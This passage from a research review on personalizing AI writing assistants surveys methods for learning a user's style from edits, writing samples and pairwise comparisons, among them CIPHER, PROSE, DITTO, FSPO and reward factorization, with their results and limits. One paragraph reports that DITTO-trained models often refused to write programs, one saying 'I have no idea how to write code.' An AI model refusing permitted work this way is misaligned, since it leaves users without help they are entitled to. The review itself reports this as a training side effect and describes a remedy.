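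Two simpler methods inferred a single description of the user's preferences for all kinds of documents. On summaries, both led to more editing than no learning, so a wrong description can be worse than none. Few-shot prompting, which showed the model five earlier drafts with their revisions, reduced the editing of summaries by about 20% but made almost no difference for emails. It also used roughly three to six times as many tokens as CIPHER.

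Gao and colleagues ran two small tests with people. In the first, seven evaluators compared 15 pairs of summaries, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the few-shot version in 73% of the pairs. In the second, three people edited 20 summaries, and CIPHER's needed about twice as much editing as those from an assistant that knew the preferences. The instructions told participants which style to prefer, so the tests show that CIPHER's text suited a given style reasonably well, but not whether CIPHER can learn a style from a real person's edits.

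### Testing the description before using it

CIPHER makes one guess per edit and tests it only on the next request. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) presents PROSE, which tests each guess immediately and learns from text the person wrote independently instead of from edits. If Ruth supplies an email, the assistant writes its own version using its current description of her style. It then compares the two, changes the description to reduce the difference, and writes the email again, up to five times.

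Next, the assistant splits the description into items, such as "use short sentences" and "mention the deadline early". A language model scores each item from −2 to 2 on how strongly Ruth's other relevant emails confirm it, and the assistant discards items with a low average. This step would probably remove the deadline item if only one of her emails had a deadline.

Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues built a new test, PLUME, because they found several faults in PRELUDE. Many of PRELUDE's preferences overlapped with each other, or matched what a language model does anyway. They also showed that edit distance can be misleading. In their example, two haikus about hot dogs, written from the same instruction, were 17 tokens apart, but one of them was 16 tokens from an ordinary sentence about hot dogs.

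In PLUME, GPT-4o wrote five samples for each of nine sets of unusual preferences. One set combined a formal tone with intense emotion, alliteration and second-person narration. GPT-4o also judged how well the assistant's texts matched these preferences. The table gives average results for four language models, on a scale where 0 is the score of an assistant with no information about the user and 100 is the score of one that knows the true preferences.

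| Method | Match with preferences |
|---|---|
| CIPHER, adapted to learn from samples | 40 |
| One-step inference with PROSE's prompts | 61 |
| PROSE | 73 |
| Few-shot prompting | 84 |
| PROSE and few-shot prompting together | 88 |

PROSE beat CIPHER by 33 points. A one-step method with the same prompts as PROSE scored 61, so 21 of those points came from better-worded prompts. Repeated refinement accounts for most of the rest. Checking the inferred preferences against other samples added less than 2 points, partly because the discarded preferences had little effect on the writing.

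Few-shot prompting with examples did better on average than PROSE's descriptions, though the two were about equal with GPT-4o as the assistant. Examples were best at conveying an overall form, such as a tweet, and descriptions were best at conveying tone, such as sharp criticism. Descriptions also use about a tenth as much space in the prompt, and a person can read and correct them.

The ranking depends on the test, however. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues also ran PRELUDE, this time telling every method which kind of document it had. PROSE reduced the average edit distance for summaries from 108 to 9, while few-shot prompting only reduced it to 104. Few-shot prompting did much better in PLUME, possibly because the simulated writer was instructed to "heavily emphasize" its preferences, so every sample displayed them prominently. Three of Ruth's ordinary emails would show her preferences much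 less clearly.

Sixteen people also compared outputs for four of the PLUME preference sets. They preferred the combined method to few-shot prompting 69% of the time and to CIPHER 92% of the time, which agrees with the ranking from the simulated tests.

### What a deleted sentence means

Suppose Ruth asks for summaries of two trade articles. Each summary has four sentences, and the last one is about software licensing and full of legal terms. Ruth deletes that sentence both times. She may dislike long summaries, dislike jargon or have no interest in licensing.

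To weigh these explanations, the assistant has to consider what else Ruth might have done under each. Let's say they are equally likely at first, and she changes one sentence per summary. If she dislikes length, she could delete any of the four sentences, so the chance that she picks the last is 1 in 4. If she dislikes jargon, she might either delete the sentence or put it into plain English, so the chance of a deletion is 1 in 2. If licensing doesn't interest her, she is certain to delete it. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

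| Explanation | Chance of this deletion | After one summary | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes length | 1/4 | 14% | 5% |
| Dislikes jargon | 1/2 | 29% | 19% |
| Not interested in licensing | 1 | 57% | 76% |

Suppose Ruth is in a hurry. She cuts the end of any summary that is too long, and she deletes sentences containing jargon because rewording them takes longer. She is certain to make the same deletion under all three explanations, so each stays at 33% however many summaries she shortens. Her deletions help distinguish between the explanations only if she edits carefully.

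A better third draft would distinguish between the explanations by covering licensing in plain words, using jargon in a sentence about something else, and ending with a plain sentence on another subject. The assistant could also ask Ruth why she deleted the sentence.

If Ruth made her edits because of the topic, CIPHER would be unlikely to infer that. Its prompt is limited to widely used preferences about "writing style and formatting", so it would probably store something like "concise". PROSE's check against other samples wouldn't help much either, because both of Ruth's edited summaries are short, avoid jargon and omit licensing.

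In a real example from *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026), a participant had to cut a summary about a Google note-taking tool to two sentences and adapt it for children. From this one edit, GPT-4o inferred 11 preferences, including brevity, simpler words, less passive voice, little jargon, no release dates and consistent use of the present tense. The last may only reflect that the participant had removed the past-tense sentence about the tool's release. The revised summary still called the tool "AI-driven", a term most people wouldn't use with children.

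### Three ways to use the same edit

CIPHER converts an edit into words, but a developer can also use edits to train the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, set out three ways to do this:

- As a demonstration, the edit trains the model to imitate Ruth's version.
- As a comparison, it trains the model to make her version more probable relative to the draft.
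- As a cost, the edit distance shows how much work the draft caused. A second model learns to predict this cost, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write drafts with a low predicted cost.

DITTO, which learns from a handful of writing samples, extends the comparison idea by treating a person's own text as better than anything the model writes.

Imitation works well if people fix drafts completely. Suppose that, whatever the draft, there is at least a probability γ that Ruth turns it into the email she would ideally like. Misra and colleagues prove that

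distance(edited emails, ideal emails) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, ideal emails)

Distance here measures how much two probability distributions over emails differ. If γ is 0.3, Ruth's edited emails are at most 70% as far from the ideal as the drafts were. A model that imitates the edited emails perfectly may still have that remaining error, and more edits of the same kind won't remove it. If Ruth never changes a draft's overall structure, γ is zero whenever the structure is wrong, and the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement.

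The comparison method doesn't have this limit, because Ruth's version only has to be better than the draft. But the drafts and edits must cover enough of the possible emails to show what brings an email closer to the ideal, and the method needs more data when they cover less. The proof also assumes that if email A is twice as likely as email B under the ideal, people are twice as likely to edit B into A as A into B. Learning from cost should need the least data when the cost follows a simple rule and the drafts already include enough good emails, but the other two methods would struggle.

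Misra and colleagues tested imitation and comparison with two kinds of simulated user. A thorough editor fixed everything that conflicted with its preferences, while a partial editor fixed only a random subset each time. They left out the cost method because it was too difficult to implement. They also tested two combinations. One trains a single model on both objectives, and the other keeps several trained models, mostly using the one whose drafts have needed the least editing but occasionally trying the rest. The table shows the edit distance as a share of the draft's length, averaged over 200 test requests from a thorough editor, so lower is better.

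| Training method | Summaries, thorough | Summaries, partial | Emails, thorough | Emails, partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparison | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

As the theory predicts, imitation improved summaries greatly when the training edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. Comparison was less sensitive to this difference with emails, but it did worse than no training with summaries and thorough edits. One problem was that models trained on comparisons tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so the researchers cut off repetition in every method's output before scoring it.

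Training one model on both objectives was clearly best for summaries, but for emails with partial edits it was barely better than no training. Switching between models was never best but always close to the best method, and the single combined model was almost as dependable by that measure. These results favour combining the two uses of an edit when nobody knows how thoroughly people will edit.

This approach needs far more than a few examples, though. The training data consisted of 10,000 edited emails and 20,000 edited summaries. Ruth would need about two years to produce 10,000 edited emails at 20 per working day. A company could pool many users' edits, but the model would then learn the preferences they share rather than those particular to Ruth.

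### When the person never edits anything

Ruth may also use an assistant just to ask questions, without revising its answers or showing it her emails. Her messages are then the only evidence of the style she prefers. Researchers often have a language model judge whether answers suit a user, but such judges may simply reward good writing. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) showed this in *APM* by telling a model to act as if it knew the user well while giving it no information about them. The judge's personalization score rose from 0.81 to 1.78.

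The APM benchmark removes this advantage by randomly linking how simulated users write to what they like to read. People who write enthusiastically might prefer persuasive answers in one run and dislike them in another. Each preference is equally likely to point in either direction, so a judge's general liking for persuasive answers cancels out on average. Spohn and colleagues prove that a model that ignores the user's history has an expected score of zero, however biased the judge is.

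The most successful method, routing, uses a trained classifier to predict a user's strongest preference from their messages, then adds a matching instruction such as "be persuasive". With two messages per user and the larger of two language models, routing won 1.79 comparisons against an unpersonalized model for every one it lost, or 64% excluding ties. An assistant given the user's strongest preference won 2.88 for every loss, or 74%. Retrieving information about similar users won only about 1.17 per loss with the larger model and made no difference with the smaller one. A method that converted the history into a numerical prompt was tested only on the smaller model and didn't help.

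Routing improved with more messages, winning 1.52 comparisons per loss with one message and 2.21 with four. But even routing relied on a lot of explicit feedback, though it came from other users and not the new one. The classifier had learned from 4,000 other simulated users who scored possible answers. With 500 such users, the ratio fell to 1.23.

APM is also harder than real life in one respect. People who write brief messages may well tend to like brief answers, and a real assistant could use that tendency, but the random link in APM is designed to remove it.

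### When a learned style meets an instruction

Suppose an assistant has learned from Ruth's invoice reminders that she likes short, direct emails, and she now asks for a warm condolence message. Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* that style instructions like this one can override what a system has learned about a person. They call this "personalization collapse".

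They tested it on texts by real people, including titles of scholarly papers. A system had to write a title for a paper and was scored on its word overlap with the author's own title. Retrieving the author's earlier work gave a score of 0.46. Adding an instruction to be warm and humorous lowered this to 0.26, and an instruction to be reflective and elaborate lowered it to 0.22. An instruction to be concise and formal left the score unchanged, probably because titles are concise anyway.

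Song and colleagues' system, PsPLUG, learns from pairs of texts in which the person's real text is preferred to one that follows the same style instruction but contains nothing personal. This is meant to isolate what is distinctive about the person beyond the requested style. PsPLUG scored 0.46 without an instruction, 0.48 with the warm one and 0.35 with the elaborate one. An earlier, similar system also avoided a collapse under the warm instruction, scoring 0.47, so collapse isn't inevitable.

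These scores exaggerate the conflict, though. The people who wrote the papers weren't told to be warm and humorous, so a system that follows that instruction should use different words from theirs. Even the score of a model with no information about the author fell from 0.43 to 0.25. Song and colleagues acknowledge that word overlap can't separate the two goals, and they also had people and a language model rate rewritten tweets. In these ratings, PsPLUG followed all four styles best, and in most of them it was best or nearly best at preserving the person's own style.

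PsPLUG also has an adjustable personalization strength. Ruth could lower it for something like her condolence message, when the occasion matters more than her habits. But the setting affects all her habits at once, and she may want to drop her usual brevity while keeping her usual greeting.

### Do simulated users edit like people?

Gröner and Chiou ran a simplified version of the editing task first with GPT-4o as the user and then with people. Both adapted summaries of Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as children watching television or busy managers. The study compared three assistants. One learned nothing, one used few-shot prompting with up to five earlier edits, and one kept a "rolling" list of inferred preferences that it updated after each edit.

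With simulated users, after one edit both learning methods beat the assistant that learned nothing, but they didn't improve significantly over the remaining summaries. With people, the rolling list improved significantly between the first and the tenth summary (p = 0.003), but few-shot prompting did not (p = 0.31).

Even that improvement may not be real. Everyone in the rolling-list group seemed to edit mainly by cutting sentences, with little or no rewording. A small edit distance can mean either that the draft was good or that the person made little effort. The rolling list also took longer to load, which may have driven away the more careful participants. Gröner and Chiou therefore concluded that neither method had shown a benefit for people.

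The experiment is too small to be conclusive. Of 76 people recruited, 64 finished. The researchers excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and another 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, assuming it always needed editing. That left 30 people in groups of 8 to 13. Restoring the 16 didn't change which method improved, but their behavior matters because real users may also leave drafts unedited. The experiment also omitted CIPHER's retrieval of similar contexts, and participants wrote for an assigned audience rather than to their own taste. The results are stronger evidence that simulated editors differ from people than that CIPHER or PROSE fails.

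GPT-4o edited very differently from people. For the children's audience, its edited texts averaged 157 tokens, while people's averaged 88. Its style was also more extreme and more consistent, which makes it easier to infer. Participants' ratings of how well a draft suited its audience correlated only weakly with how much they changed it (r = −0.32), so a method that halves the edit distance may not make people much more satisfied.

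*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators in conversations with AI agents. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to each other, which made the agents look more successful than they were with people. Language models used as judges can also be unreliable. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four models tried to predict which parts of personalized research reports real users would like, and did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Simulations are still useful for discarding weak methods with little effort, but the size of a gain in simulation is a poor predictor of how much editing a real person will save.

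### How a draft influences its editor

People who edit a draft tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues give an example with a simulated user who wanted a text about hot dogs for young children. The assistant had wrongly inferred that the user preferred a question-and-answer format, and wrote its draft that way. The simulated user made the wording childlike but kept the questions. When it wrote the text from scratch, it didn't use questions at all. An assistant that learned from the edited version could take the remaining questions as evidence that the user preferred that format.

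Real people may be more prone to this than simulated ones, since rewriting takes effort. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), writers had to edit AI-written paragraphs until the text reflected their opinion. They made so many fewer and smaller edits than expected that the researchers switched to recording only whether a writer had changed anything. Experience may help, since in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), authors generally edited AI-written abstracts less, but those with doctorates edited them substantially more. Ruth might likewise correct an email about design thoroughly and accept a bland one about insurance.

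Anchoring makes imitation riskier, because Ruth's edited emails will contain more sentences that she only tolerates. It also makes edit distance understate the burden on her, because it counts only the problems she fixed. The comparison with the draft remains valid. Edit logs from real products would replace the simulated editor with real people but would have the same problem.

PLUME avoids anchoring by having the user write every text independently. For a real person, this would remove much of the benefit of having an assistant. Participants in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) found writing alone somewhat more effortful than editing a draft, and Gröner and Chiou warn that requiring people to write from scratch would probably make such a system less pleasant to use. Emails that Ruth sent before she had an assistant also avoid anchoring, and they require no extra writing. But they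 won't show how her taste changes later, and the emails she sends from now on will increasingly reflect the assistant's habits.

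## Experiments counting how many examples or comparisons are needed

Ruth would benefit if an assistant could learn her style from only a few of her old emails. In *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) used a method called DITTO to train language models on seven or fewer texts per person. They conclude that learning from examples takes roughly a tenth as many samples as learning from pairwise comparisons. Other researchers have built systems that need only about ten comparisons from a new user, because those systems first learn from many other users.

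### How DITTO turns a few texts into many comparisons

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. With only a handful, the model soon starts to memorise them. Because DITTO treats Ruth's own text as better than anything the model writes, each of her emails can form a pair with any number of drafts, and she doesn't have to judge any of them. The method works as follows:

1. It fine-tunes the model briefly on Ruth's emails and stops before the model memorises them.
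2. The current model writes new drafts for each request that Ruth's emails answered (ten per request in the main experiments).
3. The method ranks all the texts. Ruth's emails come first, then the current model's drafts, then the drafts of each earlier version, with the oldest last.
4. It draws pairs from this ranking and trains the model on them. In 70% of the pairs, Ruth's email is ranked above a current draft, in 20% it is ranked above an older draft, and in 10% a newer draft is ranked above an older one.
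5. After every ten training steps, the updated model writes new drafts, and the ranking grows.

The main experiments used 40 training steps with about 24 pairs each, so seven texts produced nearly 1,000 comparisons.

Step 4 uses a standard technique, direct preference optimization. It gives each text *y* written for a request *x* a score, and computes a loss from the scores of the two texts in a pair:

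score(*y*) = α × log[π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*)]

loss = −E[log σ(score(*y*⁺) − score(*y*⁻))]

*y*⁺ is the higher-ranked text and *y*⁻ the lower-ranked one. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training would write *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the same probability for a fixed reference copy of the model. A text's score is therefore positive if training has made the text more likely. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*z*)) turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that Ruth prefers *y*⁺. This is the noisy choice formula for two options, with the scores as rewards and a rationality coefficient of 1. The loss is high when the predicted probability is low, and E averages this loss over the pairs. With a large α, small changes to the model are enough to fit the ranking, so the model stays close to the reference copy.

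At the start, both scores are 0, the predicted probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes each of the 100 tokens in Ruth's email 20% more probable, and each of the 100 tokens in a draft 20% less probable. With α = 0.05, as in the experiments, the scores become 0.91 and −1.12. The predicted probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.12. Imitation would only make Ruth's email more likely, but this loss also makes the model's usual phrasing less likely, such as opening with "I hope this email finds you well".

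The pairs don't show why Ruth's email ranks higher. If she typed her emails on her phone, their typos distinguish them from the drafts as clearly as her greetings do, so DITTO may well learn the typos too. Shaikh and colleagues prove that the trained model can do better than the examples under certain conditions, such as when the best achievable model is better than the examples and the trained model ends up closer to that best model than to the reference copy. But nobody can check whether this condition holds for Ruth without already knowing her preferences.

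### Tests with 20 authors and 16 participants

Shaikh and colleagues first tested DITTO on texts by ten students, who had written emails and blog posts, and ten news writers. They trained a separate copy of Mistral 7B, a small open model, on seven texts by each author. GPT-4 then judged which of two generated texts was more similar to a real text by the author. To check this judge, the researchers gave it pairs of human texts on the same topic, and it identified the right author 82% of the time.

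In a second test, 16 people recruited on Twitter, many of them PhD students, wrote two emails for each of two tasks. They could start from a GPT-4 draft, and on average they changed nearly half of it. They then compared emails the different methods wrote for two new tasks, without knowing which method wrote which. The table shows how often each method won against the others.

| Method | Students' texts | News articles | 16 participants |
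|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no personalization | 31.9% | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| GPT-4, prompt written by the participant | – | – | 46.9% |
| GPT-4, few-shot prompting | 63.9% | 53.7% | 51.6% |
| Mistral, fine-tuning only | 56.8% | 73.9% | 55.5% |
| Mistral, DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% | 68.8% |

DITTO did best on average in all three tests, although it used Mistral 7B, a much weaker model than GPT-4. But it came first for only five of the ten students, while few-shot prompting came first for three. DITTO's advantage over few-shot GPT-4 on the students' texts was not statistically significant.

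The 16 participants made 320 judgements, and each method was compared in 128 of them. DITTO won 88, fine-tuning 71, few-shot prompting 66 and the participants' own prompts 60. DITTO's lead over every other method was significant. Few-shot prompting won only six more judgements than the participants' own prompts, which is too few to conclude that four examples work better than a written prompt.

Since the participants mostly edited GPT-4 drafts, their examples probably included some sentences they only tolerated. DITTO still removed many of GPT-4's writing patterns. Phrases such as "greatly appreciate" were significantly more common in the few-shot GPT-4 emails than in DITTO's.

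Extra examples helped less after the third. On the students' texts, a second example raised DITTO's win rate by 5% relative to one example, a third brought the total gain to 11.9%, and four more brought it only to 15.4%. More computation helped more than extra examples. Generating ten drafts per example instead of two improved the win rate by 21%, and four rounds of drafting and training instead of one improved it by 31.5%, though more than six rounds made the results worse. Once Ruth has provided about three emails, 15 minutes of computing (the time DITTO took with seven examples) may therefore help more than asking her for a fourth.

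DITTO also works better when the model keeps writing new drafts during training. Its win rate on the students' texts fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when the model wrote all its drafts at the start. Leaving out the pairs that ranked newer drafts above older ones lowered the win rate by only 2 points.

### Imitation by newer models without training

These tests compared DITTO with models from 2023 and 2024. If newer models can pick up a style from a few texts in the prompt, Ruth doesn't need to train anything. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested this on emails, blogs, news articles and forum posts by 400 ordinary writers. Each of six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, received five random texts by a writer and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in the same style. Software trained to recognise authors then evaluated the results.

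The models came reasonably close to the writers' styles in news and emails but struggled with blogs and forums. A detector still easily recognised the models' texts as AI-written, and giving the models more examples helped little. Similarly, Shaikh and colleagues found that few-shot GPT-4 lost to DITTO more often than it won, however many examples it received.

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) repeated the exercise with six models current in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus and GPT 5.2. The models had to imitate 100 Amazon reviewers from sample reviews in the prompt. The researchers measured style with software that turns each text into a list of numbers. Two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. The researchers counted an imitation as successful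 if it was within about 0.26 of the reviewer's own writing.

Most models rarely managed this, even though the researchers had picked reviewers whose style was unusually consistent. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples, which it did far more than people reuse their own. Such copying would help an impersonator less than you would expect from its score. Ruth may not mind if her invoice reminders repeat her old phrases, but copying won't help with an email unlike any she has sent before.

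These two studies measure something different from DITTO's win rates. A win rate only shows which of two imitations is better, so a method can beat all its rivals and still sound little like the person. But Ruth may not want an assistant that sounds exactly like her, so she might choose to send an email that fails an authorship test.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026) found that consistency among a writer's examples was the most robust predictor of successful imitation across models, while a distinctive style did not reliably predict it. Shaikh and colleagues found a moderate correlation (r = 0.42) between the similarity of an author's examples and DITTO's gain over few-shot prompting. Three invoice reminders would therefore probably teach a system more about Ruth's invoice reminders than one reminder, one refusal and one thank-you note would, but they would not show it how she writes anything else.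 Shaikh and colleagues suggest grouping a person's documents by style and training a separate add-on for each group, which would require a few examples of every kind.

### What a model can lose

Training a model on a few texts can damage abilities unrelated to those texts. After DITTO training, models often refused to write programs, and one answered, "I have no idea how to write code." Shaikh and colleagues tested the model for one randomly chosen author on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Training lowered the share it solved on the first attempt from 31% to 13%.

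DITTO leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter, which software can switch on or off. The researchers showed the general model the author's examples and asked it whether each new task needed the adapter. When they used the adapter only for those tasks, the score returned to 31%. If Ruth's assistant worked this way, it could use the adapter for emails and switch it off for spreadsheets.

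But programming problems are easy to tell apart from emails. If Ruth asks for an email that explains a tax calculation, the assistant has to write in her style and use its general abilities at once, and the test doesn't show whether the adapter would harm the calculation. Few-shot prompting and written descriptions avoid this risk because they don't change the model.

### Four emails against 500 comparisons

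The order-of-magnitude claim comes from a direct comparison of the two kinds of feedback. In the DITTO paper, one author wrote four emails, two inviting lab colleagues to eat ice cream and two cancelling a seminar, and then judged 500 pairs of drafts generated by Mistral 7B. The researchers used DITTO to train one model on the four emails and direct preference optimization to train others on up to 500 comparisons, then compared 20 pairs of outputs.

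Even with all 500 comparisons, the second approach came no closer to DITTO. The researchers then repeated the experiment with drafts from a copy of Mistral that they had fine-tuned on the four emails. This time the comparisons helped, but 500 still weren't enough to match DITTO.

The emails suggest why. One invitation opens with "ATTENTION!!! VERY URGENT!!" and another promises "EYE SCREAM". Shaikh and colleagues found that Mistral's ordinary drafts were unlike the author's writing, so the author could usually only pick the less unsuitable of two drafts. In principle, 500 comparisons could yield up to 500 bits of information, enough to distinguish a great many styles, but the drafts being compared didn't contain the style the author wanted.

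For this person and these drafts, the experiment supports a difference of at least an order of magnitude (a factor of ten), because 500 comparisons, 125 times the number of emails, still didn't work as well as four emails. But because the two methods never performed equally well, we can't estimate from the experiment how many comparisons equal one email, even for this person.

The result may not apply to people in general, because it comes from a single researcher with an unusual style and a clear idea of the emails they wanted. It also rests on only 20 pairs of outputs, and with that few, either of two equally good methods could easily win anywhere from 6 to 14. In the second version, the drafts came from a model that had already learned from the four emails, so this version tested comparisons added to examples rather than comparisons alone.

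The two training procedures also differed in that DITTO kept generating new drafts as the model improved, while the author judged drafts that the researchers had generated beforehand. DITTO lost 13 points when it was limited to drafts generated beforehand. In addition, no algorithm chose informative pairs for the author to compare. A few comparisons might have revealed a lot about this author if a model had written some drafts with jokes and capital letters and others without.

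Finally, the result is a count of items and doesn't measure the user's effort. Suppose an email takes five minutes to write and a comparison takes 20 seconds. Four emails then take 20 minutes and 500 comparisons take nearly three hours, so the ratio is about 8 to 1 in time, compared with 125 to 1 in items. These times are invented, but the gap in time will be much smaller than the gap in items as long as writing an email takes much longer than making a comparison.

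### Comparisons that build on other people's answers

The model had to learn everything about one person's taste from the author's 500 comparisons. Three systems, each in a different way, instead learn in advance how people's tastes tend to differ, then use a new person's answers only to find where that person fits within those differences.

In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, to make better use of comparisons in its input. At each training step, the model is given a few of one simulated user's choices between pairs of answers and trained to favour the answer that user chose in another pair. Different users want different answers to the same question, so the model can only do well by using the choices it has been given. For a new user, those choices go into the input, and the model doesn't need retraining.

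This required over a million preferences from simulated users. Their initial descriptions, based on age, region and gender, often didn't determine which answer they would prefer. In such cases a language model picked an answer at random and added a matching preference to the description. Before this change, the simulated users' repeated answers to the same question were almost as unpredictable as coin flips. Afterwards, they were about as predictable as those of someone who gives the same answer 97% of the time. Real people may be less consistent, in which case the system would need more answers from them.

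With eight choices per simulated user, FSPO's answers won 82.6% of comparisons against the original model. The same model without FSPO's training, given the same kind of choices in its prompt, won 63.2%. When FSPO wrote a description of the user before answering, its win rate rose to 90.3%, close to the 90.9% the original model reached when given the user's true description.

Singh and colleagues then tested FSPO with 50 people, who each chose between answers to nine questions and then judged answers to 11 new ones. They preferred FSPO's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time, and to those of a model fine-tuned on varied answers 72.3% of the time. When Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) first released *FSPO*, they had tested only 25 people, who preferred FSPO's answers 71.2% and 72.3% of the time in the same two comparisons.

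Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, assume that everyone's reward function is a mixture of the same few ingredients:

reward for person *i* = λ₁φ₁ + λ₂φ₂ + … + λ_Jφ_J

Each φ is a base reward function that scores a response on one quality, and each λ is the weight that the person gives that quality. For example, two base functions could score brevity and warmth, and Ruth's weights for them might be 2 and 0.5. The system learns the base functions from a table of many users' choices between the same pairs of responses, so nobody has to name the qualities in advance. It looks for the smallest set of functions that explains the choices, and about six were enough in one of the datasets.

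For a new person, only the weights are missing. The system estimates them from comparisons and chooses each question to reduce its uncertainty. If φ now stands for the difference between two responses on all the base functions, the next pair is the one with the largest value of

√(φᵀ H⁻¹ φ)

H is a matrix that records what the earlier answers have revealed. If Ruth has already answered several questions about brevity, H is large in that direction, and a pair that differs in warmth will have a higher value than another pair that differs in brevity. Answers the system could have predicted add little to H. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Once it has the weights, the system can generate several responses and return the one with the highest reward, without changing the language model.

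Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, who each compared 30 pairs of responses. The system learned from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, the volunteers chose between an ordinary GPT-4o response and a personalized version of it, without knowing that the purpose had changed. They chose the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%). The base functions came from simulated users who differed in seven attributes, such as whether they liked long or short responses.

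*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes each person as a blend of *K* typical people, or prototypes. Ruth might be 70% like one prototype and 30% like another. In one version of PAL, each prototype has an ideal response, represented as a point in space. The blend gives Ruth's ideal point, and the system predicts she will prefer whichever response is closer to it. The prototypes and the measure of distance come from other people's comparisons, so the system only has to learn the *K* percentages for Ruth.

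With ten comparisons from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their choices between summaries of Reddit posts. Two earlier methods that treat every new user as average predicted about 55% correctly. But the preferences in this test were artificial. One group always preferred the longer summary and the other always preferred the shorter one, so a single error-free answer would have revealed which group a user was in. Chen and colleagues didn't test PAL's text predictions on new people with preferences of their own.

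Results on an artificial task may not carry over to other tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues compared PAL with their own method, reward factorization, on users they simulated. With 20 answers per user, PAL beat unpersonalized responses 61% of the time, compared with 85% for reward factorization. They had an interest in their own method doing better, but they gave each method the same number of tuning runs.

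### How prior knowledge changes the count

Chen and colleagues derive a formula that separates what the new person contributes from what everyone else does. For a simplified version of PAL, the extra prediction error for a new user is at most roughly

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K / m)

Here *m* is the number of comparisons from the new user, *N* is the number of earlier users, *K* is the number of prototypes and *D* is the number of dimensions that describe a response. If Ruth answers four times as many questions, the second term halves but the first doesn't change, so her answers can't make up for a shared model that has learned from too few people. With 100 dimensions and two prototypes, *N* has to be well above 10,000 for the formula to guarantee much. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so a system may do better in practice.

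FSPO's simulations show the same trade-off. The table gives FSPO's win rate against the original model when Singh and colleagues varied either the number of choices from the new user or the amount of training data from each earlier user.

| Choices from the new user | Training data per earlier user | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 65.7% |
| 2 | All | 69.3% |
| 4 | All | 72.1% |
| 8 | All | 82.6% |
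| 8 | Half | 78.3% |
| 8 | A tenth | 70.1% |

Eight choices with a tenth of the training data worked about as well as two choices with all of it. So a claim that a method needs eight comparisons is incomplete without the amount of earlier training data.

Reward factorization provides the most direct evidence, because Shenfeld and colleagues kept the type of feedback the same and removed the prior knowledge of how people differ. A reward model that learned from each simulated user separately needed about 25 times as many answers to do equally well, which would turn 15 comparisons into about 375. The hundreds of comparisons in the DITTO experiment are therefore not surprising for a system that starts without this knowledge, and they are weak evidence of how many a system with it would need.

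Some of the gains in these studies may not come from personalization, though. In FSPO's simulations, a model trained on preferences in the ordinary way, without information about the individual user, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. FSPO needed more than four choices per user to do better than that. The study with real people didn't include this model, so part of the 68.2% may reflect answers that most people like better. The same applies to the 67% for reward factorization, because the volunteers never saw responses based on an average person's weights. Giving some participants responses personalized for somebody else would show how much of the gain depends on the individual.

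| Method | From the new person | Learned beforehand from | Real people tested | Win rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 4 emails | No other individual users | 16 | 68.8% against four alternatives |
| FSPO | 9 comparisons | Over a million simulated preferences | 50 | 68.2% against the original model |
| Reward factorization | 15 comparisons | Simulated users with seven attributes | 28 | 67% against GPT-4o |
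| PAL | 10 to 20 comparisons | Users who prefer long or short summaries | None | – |

The similar win rates in the table don't show that four emails are as informative as nine or fifteen comparisons, because the opponents and tasks were different. DITTO's participants judged emails written for them to send, while FSPO's judged advice on general questions, where the content of an answer may matter more than its style. A fair test would compare learning from examples with learning from comparisons on the same tasks and with the same prior knowledge, which none of these studies did. DITTO might need fewer emails if it had first learned how other people's emails differ.

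Prior knowledge helps only with differences seen among earlier users. Chen and colleagues point out that PAL can't represent anyone whose preferences fall outside the range of its prototypes. FSPO had a milder version of this problem when writing film reviews. It won 80.4% of comparisons for types of simulated user it had seen in training, but 73.6% for new combinations of familiar traits, such as a user who wanted reviews to be both short and negative.

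Ruth's preference for short emails is common enough that a system that has learned from other users should detect it from a few comparisons. If she also ends every email to long-standing clients with a joke about fonts, the system probably won't have learned from earlier users to ask about that, and none of the drafts it shows her will contain such a joke. A single old email to one of those clients would reveal the habit.

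## Experiments in which people describe their preferences or answer questions
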